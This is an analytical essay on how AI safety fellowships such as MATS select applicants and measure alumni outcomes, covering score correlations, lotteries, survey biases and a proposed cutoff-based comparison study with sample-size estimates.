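If scores correlate with later performance at 0.5, an applicant exactly at the cutoff, the 94th percentile, will outperform one at the 90th percentile 54% of the time and one at the 30th percentile 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the figures are 52% and 68%. Scores are therefore a good basis for a floor that removes clearly weak applicants, but almost no basis for choosing between people just above and just below the cutoff. A floor at the 30th percentile would still leave 1,540 people for 132 places, so ranking applicants in broad bands also helps.

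A single ranking of candidates also suits some mentors better than others. MATS found that mentors in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors working on control, the effort to keep an AI system safe even if it is working against its users, favoured software engineering and soft skills.

A second look at people near the cutoff is a better use of reviewers' time than debating their order. If k assessments each correlate r with later performance and ρ with one another, their average has a correlation of

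r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If three assessments each correlate at 0.3 with later impact and at 0.3 with each other, their combined score correlates at 0.41 with later impact. Reviewers in some American grant programmes agree with each other about this well. The share of future top performers who are admitted then rises from 21% with one assessment to 31% with three. If the three reviewers read the same CV and their scores correlate at 0.8, the combined correlation is only 0.32. Reviewers should therefore write down their scores before they talk to each other, and a programme gains more from a different kind of evidence than from another reviewer of the same CV.

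Several fellowships that assess the same applicants can find more future top performers than one large fellowship. Suppose three programmes each admit 6% of the pool, using scores that correlate with later performance at r = 0.3 and have unrelated errors. Then 51% of future top performers get into at least one, compared with 45% for a single programme with three times the places and one score. Real programmes see the same CVs and referees, so the gain is smaller.

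If selection scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later impact, one rejection lowers an applicant's chance of being in the future top 1% only from 1% to 0.84%. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to 0.64%. Even three unrelated rejections at 0.3 leave it at about 0.6%.

Programmes could make it easier for rejected applicants to be considered elsewhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling people who met the bar that they did, letting near misses go straight to the interview stage at other programmes, and keeping a shared database of strong rejected candidates. Many application forms already ask for permission to share data. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by track and by how ready an applicant should be, which would help organisers suggest a suitable alternative when they reject someone. The placements are rough, but more useful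 to applicants than a rejection alone.

A programme could also use a lottery to choose among candidates whose scores are too close to separate. In the example, it could admit the 88 highest-scoring candidates outright and draw the other 44 from the next 88. At a correlation of 0.5, it would then admit 39% of future top performers instead of 40%. Drawing all 132 from the top 264 would reduce that to 28%, so a lottery loses few top performers only if it is limited to a narrow band of scores. A narrow lottery would spare reviewers some pointless arguments and let the programme honestly tell those who lost the draw that chance decided. Those candidates would also give the programme a fair comparison group.

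The main objection to a lottery is that mentors have to work with whoever wins. For summer 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, and mentors had already ranked them below others. Some of those preferences reflect how well a mentor and applicant fit together, which scores don't measure. A lottery would meet less resistance if it were used earlier, to decide which borderline applicants reach the mentors.

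### Tight selection or wider entry

The first argument for tight selection is that supervision is limited. MATS has about 100 mentors for some 120 fellows per cohort, so doubling the intake would mean finding many new mentors or halving the attention each fellow gets. If a few people produce most of the impact, that attention should go to the candidates most likely to be among them. In the table's most favourable case for selection, the next 6% are worth only half as much as the first 6%. Employers want people who can already work alone, so a larger and less closely supervised cohort might mostly produce more unsuccessful job applicants.

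The same table can also support wider entry. In every row, the next 6% are well above the average applicant, and in three of the four they are worth at least two-thirds as much as the group admitted. Nobody can tell at the application stage which few will matter most, and a programme that admits 6% probably rejects most of them. Some of those people will not try again, as happened after near misses at the NIH. When a fellowship has an empty place and a mentor willing to take someone on, it only needs a minimum standard.

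Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but give up most of the research output. If a programme took the top 24% of applicants (528 people) for four weeks and kept the best quarter for another eight, 38% of future top performers would finish the full twelve weeks, compared with 21% if it chose the same number by application alone. This assumes that applications correlate at 0.3 with later performance and the trial at 0.5, with unrelated errors.

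But the scheme doubles the weeks of supervision, from 1,584 to 3,168. With the same amount of supervision, the programme could run 264 full fellowships and admit 35% of the future top performers. If the trial predicts no better than the application did, the trial scheme would admit only 27% of them. So trials are hardly better than a larger cohort unless a month of work reveals a lot about a person. Interviewees told MATS that even a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A month may be long enough to see whether someone suits a particular team, but that is a narrower question and mostly one for employers.

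On these numbers, programmes should fund plenty of cheap second assessments of candidates and fill the places they have. The case for expanding far beyond the supply of mentors is much weaker.

### What a paper signals now

These calculations take a correlation as given, and nearly all the known correlations date from before AI could write a paper. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rewrote the conference's rules for 2027. The committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that it did so because AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR went from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

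STOC's new rules make authors answerable for what they submit. They require named human authors, at most five submissions per author, public posting, and disclosure of any substantial AI use. Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them is visible. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Submissions surged despite the limit of five, to 1,665. That is about twice as many as in either of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect.

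In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow passes on advice from a group of theory faculty, who suggest that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 or later, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They also suggest testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain the proofs at a blackboard. Fortnow adds that judging people by AI-assisted papers may reward good prompting and access to the more expensive models.

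In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes European hiring committees that already ask applicants for three papers and judge those, and notes that the German and Dutch research funders also restrict how many publications an applicant may attach. Huiberts says the practice is far from universal, and had encountered it in only one or two job applications.

If each paper still reflects its author's ability, a cap of three papers discards useful information, because under the Q model ten papers are a much more reliable guide than three. The cap makes sense if extra papers now take little effort to produce, or if a committee would read three papers carefully but only count ten. It rarely affects fellowship applicants, who seldom have more than three papers. Fellowships could instead adopt the advice to test whether applicants understand their own work.

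AI tools may have weakened the old correlations between early and later output, depending on how they change paper counts. Among new biology PhDs, early paper counts correlated at about 0.37 with later output. If AI tools now add papers in numbers that are unrelated to research ability and vary between people as much as the original counts did, the correlation drops to about 0.26. If the tools instead multiply everyone's output by the same factor, the correlation does not change. It could rise if directing AI agents well becomes a large part of research and early papers reflect that skill.

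No data can settle this yet, because the careers in question have just begun and the study of open-source developers could have detected only a large change. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student in applied mathematics, argues in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that institutions should not wait. Harlev wants job listings in the current hiring cycle to name the activities that will stay valuable as AI improves, and committees to weight them heavily. This would at least tell applicants what to aim for, though the committees would also be guessing which activities will stay valuable.

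Applications have the same ambiguity. MATS found that applications with more AI-written text, as measured by detection software, did worse even though no stated rule prohibited it. This favours applicants who guess the unwritten rule, and MATS recommended making the policy explicit.

### What safety employers look for

Employers have already moved away from judging candidates by their papers. The people MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. This makes sense given the evidence on short publication records, since months of working together show how someone handles a failed experiment, which a paper leaves out. But relying on experience and endorsements favours people who already know someone in the field. A fellowship can offset this for the outsiders it admits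 by giving them a mentor whose endorsement employers trust.

Most technical organisations in the interviews currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. A majority expect people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. Interviewees also reported that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. Asking junior candidates to find faults in AI-written code may now be a better test than asking them to write code from scratch, although nobody has measured how well either predicts later work.

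Anthropic takes a similar view in the call for its residency, which it aims at professors, technical founders and senior engineers. It writes that the ability to frame an agenda and "judge what is worth doing" is increasingly what matters most in AI research. Employers thus say they most want a quality that even experienced safety researchers struggled to agree on when they compared research proposals. Hiring established people partly avoids the problem, because employers can judge them on a decade of project choices. Juniors have no such record, and a preference for "research taste" may in practice favour those who share the interviewer's views.

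Interviewees asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They gave ordinary academic references little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant". These evaluations would help only if employers could see how the same mentor had scored other fellows. MATS mentors give average scores of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10, so a fellow with a 7.5 sounds strong but is about average. Mentors would also have a reason to score more generously if jobs depended on the evaluations.

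## How fellowships measure their success

Fellowships collect most of the published figures on their own alumni. Like mentors, they have a reason to be generous, because they use those figures to recruit applicants and raise money. Most fellowships report the share of alumni working in AI safety, the papers alumni have written, or alumni's own estimates of how much the programme helped.

### Alumni surveys and placement rates

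In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 46% of the total, responded to a MATS survey. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Many alumni surveys have much lower response rates. The University of Maine Alumni Association's *Alumni Impact Study* had a response rate of about 14%, which it describes as similar to those of recent surveys at MIT and Stanford.

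Still, more than half of the MATS alumni did not answer the survey, and people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys. The four programmes had about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't answer worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

MATS also asked whether alumni's publications would have happened without the programme, and 78% said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% is presumably a share of that group and amounts to about 38 people. "Possibly" is also a weak claim, and MATS did not separate it from "probably". Another 10% said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Some answers were unfavourable, and one respondent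 called the experience slightly negative because it left them feeling that they had no place in the field.

MATS published newer figures in its call for summer 2026 applicants. It counted 446 fellows over four years, and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded startups in the field. MATS also surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It gives no response rate and warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

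The employer figures from the 2025 survey look wrong. They show 94% of respondents from the latest extension group working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models. In the accompanying text, the share working at an AI safety organisation is 50% to 80% or more across cohorts. Nearly a third of the respondents in the table were from the summer 2025 cohort and were either still in the programme or had only just left it.

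MATS was more candid in its retrospective on its 2024 extension. It contacted the 36 fellows about five months after the extension ended, and 18 replied. Of those, 61% were working full time on AI safety and three (17%) had no job. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. The retrospective is inconsistent about publications. In one place it reports that 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, and in another that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. Since 75% published something, the first version implies 43% of the cohort.

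Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the largest dataset that covers several programmes, with 647 public profiles of people from nine fellowships. It estimates that about 80% still work in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly with AI tools and personal judgement, and told a reader that there was no formal definition of working in AI safety. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, because Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field are probably less likely to do so. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

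Clay also found that 11% of the alumni had done another fellowship afterwards. A programme that counts its alumni while some are in another fellowship could therefore record that fellowship as a job in the field.

AI Safety Camp, which puts people into project teams with a research mentor, paid an outside firm to estimate how many researchers it had added to the field. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) checked the records of 101 participants and found 21 who had published on AI after the camp but not before, leaving out the camp project itself. After removing those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they were left with eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

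Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants, and four of the 24 who answered said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp made no difference to anyone who did not answer, that is 4 of 249 participants, or 1.6%. They estimated the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. Sampling error alone would give about that range for eight people out of 101, so their estimate does not account for uncertainty about whether those eight would have moved into AI safety anyway.

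The camp proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for roughly 100 people, or $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The report's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 uses the two middle estimates. For comparison, grants for a year of skill-building averaged $53,000. Holton and Yagudin did not assess the quality of the new researchers' work. The report discloses that the firm's directors were alumni of the camp.

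### Why quick paper counts mislead

Paper counts avoid the problem of non-response because anyone can look papers up, but they depend heavily on when the papers are counted. MATS tracked alumni papers up to May 2026 and listed alumni who stayed for the extension separately. The last column of this table combines the two groups for each intake.

| Intake | Main programme | Left after main programme, with a paper | Took the extension, with a paper | Whole intake |
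|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 | Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | Winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 | none yet | 14% |

The gap between 31 of 33 fellows in the sixth extension group and 12 of 87 in the ninth intake (13 of 87 in another table of the same analysis) doesn't by itself show that the programme collapsed. The sixth group had had nearly two years and had spent months longer on funded research. Its members had also been selected for the extension, which had accepted 36 of 50 applicants in the round before.

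Even MATS's figure of six months for the ninth intake seems too high. If its main programme ended in late March, as the fifth intake's did, its fellows had finished only about six weeks before the count. Citations take even longer to accumulate. Fellows in the sixth extension group averaged 38, compared with 2 for those in the ninth intake.

A growing programme will look as if it is getting worse if it reports the share of all its alumni who have published, because its newest fellows have had little time to publish. Suppose three-quarters of every cohort eventually publish, but only 14% do so in the first few months. A programme with four cohorts of 60, one of them recent, would report that 60% of its alumni had published. If the recent cohort had 120 people instead, the figure would be 51%, although nothing about the fellows or the teaching had changed.

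A fellowship can compare its cohorts fairly by counting output over the same window for each, such as papers posted within 18 months of the start, and waiting until the window has closed. However, any fixed window favours projects that can be finished within it. Fellows on the 2024 extension already planned around the May deadlines for machine learning conferences. A fellowship that counted papers after six months would reward mentors for setting small, safe projects.

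### An audit of 17 programmes

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examines how 17 programmes support claims about their results. Thomas-Walters searched the programmes' public material with the help of AI, then checked every figure against the live page. None had published a comparison group of any kind, whether rejected applicants, matched controls or a randomised trial, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. One gave the full cost per outcome, two gave the response rate behind their survey claims, and two printed caveats next to their headline figure.

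Some of the strongest claims had the least support. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, told potential applicants that 90% of alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which places people in AI policy, gave a figure of 70% (58 of 83) in a donation appeal. Thomas-Walters found no impact report from either. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, said that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months, but did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted.

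Other programmes publish success stories instead of rates. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows, gives twelve testimonials and names 27 alumni who work on AI risk. Kairos, which runs several talent programmes and has raised $50 million, said a "shallow retrospective" had identified around 80 people who got full-time roles. Neither figure shows how many alumni did something else.

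Thomas-Walters also concluded that better-funded programmes tended to be evaluated less rigorously, since the only programme to publish an outside assessment was AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in the comments that the camp commissioned its report because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had no such need. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never published them. So the audit shows what programmes have made public, and funders may know more. But applicants and smaller donors can't use an unpublished evaluation, and nobody outside can check its method.

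Kidd would welcome an independent evaluator for the field but thinks it would need rare expertise in AI safety strategy. Nobody can directly observe the value of most safety work, which lies in preventing a catastrophe, and researchers disagree about whether some well-known techniques help at all. A critic replied that finding the best available use of a grantmaker's money is a different job from measuring what a programme caused. Both points seem right, because judging whether a paper matters takes expertise, while finding out whether a rejected applicant has a job in the field takes hardly any.

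The audit has already had some effect. ML4Good, which runs eight-day training bootcamps and was not among the 17, published its impact assessment soon afterwards. Its staff commented that the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an adjustment for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good had no comparison group but hopes to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kidd said that MATS was also preparing an updated impact analysis.

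### The proposal to compare people around the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, using the scores that programmes already hold. The main outcome would be whether people were working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publication as a secondary outcome. Researchers could find most of this data on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study would not need a new survey or disturb a running cohort.

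In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues, partly from this figure, that such motivated people would probably have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. But someone willing to come unpaid might still have needed the mentor, and only a comparison group could show how many did.

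Kidd objected that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not claim that they would never have arrived without it. Thomas-Walters answered that speed is easier to measure, because researchers can observe how long both fellows and near-miss applicants take to get their first role. Speed could also matter a lot. If 120 fellows each started a safety job six months earlier than they would have otherwise, the field would gain 60 years of research work per cohort, even if every near-miss applicant eventually caught up.

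Kidd's other objections were mostly to a commenter's suggestion that MATS should randomise places among its best applicants for one round. Kidd expects AI that matches human abilities within a few years, so a slightly weaker cohort could be a serious loss. Mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors would not accept people they had not picked. The most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme. These are serious objections to a trial but much weaker ones to a study of past records, which would not change who gets in. The cohorts from 2022 to 2024 are already old enough to study.

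The mentors' role complicates the design because MATS ranks applicants separately for each stream instead of using a single cutoff. A study would have to compare, within each stream, the lowest-ranked person who got an offer with the highest-ranked person who did not, much as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grant competitions. The summer 2026 waiting list is an obvious comparison group, although some people on it may have got places when others declined.

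#### The few who matter most

Several commenters thought that a cutoff study would look at the wrong people. One, who works with ML4Good, said that a cohort of 15 is run mostly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Those three are never near the cutoff, so the study would not measure what the programme did for them.

Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a safety job without the fellowship, so the programme may change their careers the least. Graddy-Reed and colleagues' study of American doctoral students provides some support for this, since the strongest students gained the least from winning a fellowship. But a small change in a very productive person's career could still matter more than a large change in an average person's. If Apollo Research really would not exist without MATS,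 that may outweigh dozens of ordinary placements, and a study of borderline applicants would miss it.

So the study would answer a narrower question, as Thomas-Walters acknowledges. It could show whether a funder should pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the first 60 were worth funding. Matching fellows with similar rejected applicants, as Heggeness and colleagues did for NIH fellowships, would cover more of the range of applicants, but probably not the very strongest, since a programme rejects almost none of them.

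#### Jobs that somebody else would have filled

A fellow's new job adds to the field only if they would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone just as good. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on whether employers would have found someone just as good. This question matters most for junior researchers, who are probably the least scarce people in AI safety. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to the field, but a better CV may only decide which of two similar candidates gets the job.

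Displacement can also distort the cutoff study. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for the same 120 jobs. Without the programme, 60 from each group would be hired, but with it, 80 fellows and 40 near misses are hired. The study would find a gap of 40 percentage points even though the number of people in the field had not changed.

It would help to ask hiring managers at the time of hiring, as Thomas-Walters suggests, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. One commenter pointed out that even if every fellow would have been hired anyway, a fellowship saves employers the work of finding and assessing people. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested measuring this by asking managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

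#### Consent

Applicants gave programmes their details for admissions decisions, and tracking their careers is a different use of that data. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends that programmes either ask past applicants for consent to the new use or document a legitimate interest in the research. Analysts should work with data that has no names attached, and no report should single anyone out.

Asking rejected applicants for fresh consent could bring back the problem the study was meant to avoid, because those who have since done well, or who still care about the field, are more likely to reply. A checkbox on the application form is better, because people tick it before they know the result. Selectors should not see the answer until they have made their decisions.

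### How many people a study needs

Most cohorts are too small to show anything but a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 80% of fellows and 60% of near misses end up in the field, detecting the difference takes about 80 people per group (7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04). If 70% of near misses do, it takes about 290 per group.

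A cutoff study needs a larger sample than a randomized trial because it must separate the effect of admission from the effect of having a higher score, which is hard when everyone above the cutoff got in and everyone below it did not. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff and outcomes rise in a straight line with the score, the sample has to be four times as large.

| Fellows and near misses in the field | People per group, simple comparison | People per group, cutoff design |
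|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 310 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 1,160 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 4,360 |

MATS had about 63 near misses in summer 2026. At that rate, it would need five cohorts to detect the largest of these effects with a cutoff design, and more than 18 to detect the next largest. Most other programmes are far smaller. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 12 to 16 for LASR Labs and 30 for ARENA, a training programme for safety engineers.

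A programme could use a smaller sample if it compared fellows directly with near misses and ignored their scores, but the result would be biased. Suppose a programme admits the top 6% of applicants and compares them with the next 6%, and its scores correlate at 0.3 with whatever gets people into the field. If 60% of the near misses succeed, about 67% of the fellows would succeed even if the fellowship had no effect. Comparing only the half of each group closest to the cutoff reduces this bias to about 3 percentage points, but also halves the sample.

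Pooling several programmes is the practical answer, and Thomas-Walters recommends it. The pooled average could hide one very good programme among several useless ones. Pooling would also reveal overlaps, since someone who just missed MATS may have spent the same summer at another fellowship. Researchers studying MATS alone would then unknowingly be comparing it with its competitors. Kairos expects SPAR, its remote mentoring programme, to take well over 500 people in one round, so at least one programme may be large enough to run a useful study alone.

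Small studies are still worth publishing if they report their uncertainty. With 60 people per group, if the result is 70% for fellows and 60% for near misses, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in favour of the near misses to 27 points in favour of the fellows. One commenter worried that readers would take such a result as proof that a programme does not work. Another replied that failing to find an effect is not evidence that there is none.

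### A measurement plan

A fellowship could collect most of the data it needs at four points. The last column of the table shows how a programme, or the people in it, could improve the figures without doing any more good.

| When | What to record | What it can show | How it can be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Scores and ranks of all applicants, the cutoff, who already works in the field, consent to follow-up | Which people to compare later | Admitting people who already have a job lined up |
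| End of programme | Scores from the mentor and an outside reader, the fellow's other options, a survey of everyone | Quality of the work, and what fellows think they gained | Generous mentors, small safe projects |
| 18 months after the decision | Full-time safety work, time to first role, and papers in a fixed window, for fellows and near misses | Whether the programme got people into the field, or got them there sooner | Loose definitions, temporary jobs for alumni, leaving out people who are hard to find |
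| Five years after the decision | Who is still in the field, what they have built, led or published | Whether early gains lasted, and the rare large successes | Choosing the measure afterwards, claiming successes that other programmes also claim |

Fellowships can easily record what applicants are doing at admission, but nobody can reconstruct that record properly later. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of the 342 people the course accepted, or 5%, were already working on AI safety, and compares that with how many did so later. A selective fellowship might start at 30% or 40%, so a placement rate of 80% would be a much smaller increase than if it had started at 5%. Selectors should also note when a mentor passed over a higher-scoring applicant and why, since a cutoff study is only fair if analysts know about the exceptions.

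Organisers still have some leverage over fellows at the end of the programme. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes an anonymous survey that every graduate completed. To receive their stipend, students had to confirm on a separate form that they had filled it in. Organisers can also use this time to ask fellows what other offers they turned down, while they still remember. They can't yet judge the programme's effect well, because applicants who narrowly missed a place have no project to compare. An outside reader could check whether a mentor's assessment is too generous, but safety researchers agreed so little about research proposals that one reader's score is not enough.

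A check 18 months after the start of a fellowship is early for some fellows. A MATS fellow who takes the longest extension is still in the programme at month 15, and until then should count as a fellow, not as someone the field has hired. Three of the 18 people who answered the 2024 follow-up were without work five months after their extension, so some of those leaving at month 15 will still be looking at month 18. A programme could add a check at 30 months, or report time to first role, which does not depend on a single date.

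Programmes should define safety work before they look at the results, including whether it covers unfunded independent researchers, doctoral students, and engineers at frontier labs who spend a day a week on safety. Someone who does not know which applicants got in should apply the definition. Programmes should keep people they cannot trace in the denominator and also report the result without them, as in the calculation for the 2024 survey. They should publish these choices in advance, as one commenter advised, because whoever runs the study could otherwise try several versions and keep the one with the best result.

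These results will arrive too late to guide the next round of admissions. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, so it will have chosen four or five more cohorts before the first 18-month figures come in. The figures are better suited to longer-term decisions, such as whether a funder should expand a programme.

A five-year follow-up is ambitious, but Generation, a job-training nonprofit, tracks its graduates' employment and finances for up to five years. MATS's earliest cohort is now reaching the five-year mark. That cohort is too small for statistics, but checking it would show how many alumni MATS can still find.

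A head start can also fade within five years. If applicants who narrowly missed a place have caught up by then, the 18-month gap reflected time saved, and the programme could not claim to have created new researchers. Outside panels should judge larger contributions, including tools, organisations and policy work that citations miss. A simple comparison would need about 430 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who start organisations, so the rarest successes will have to be assessed through case studies.

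Adding up the case studies would count some successes twice. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two founders of Apollo Research among their alumni, and MATS lists Apollo among the startups its alumni co-founded. Both programmes may have been necessary for Apollo's founding, in which case each can truthfully claim full credit for it.
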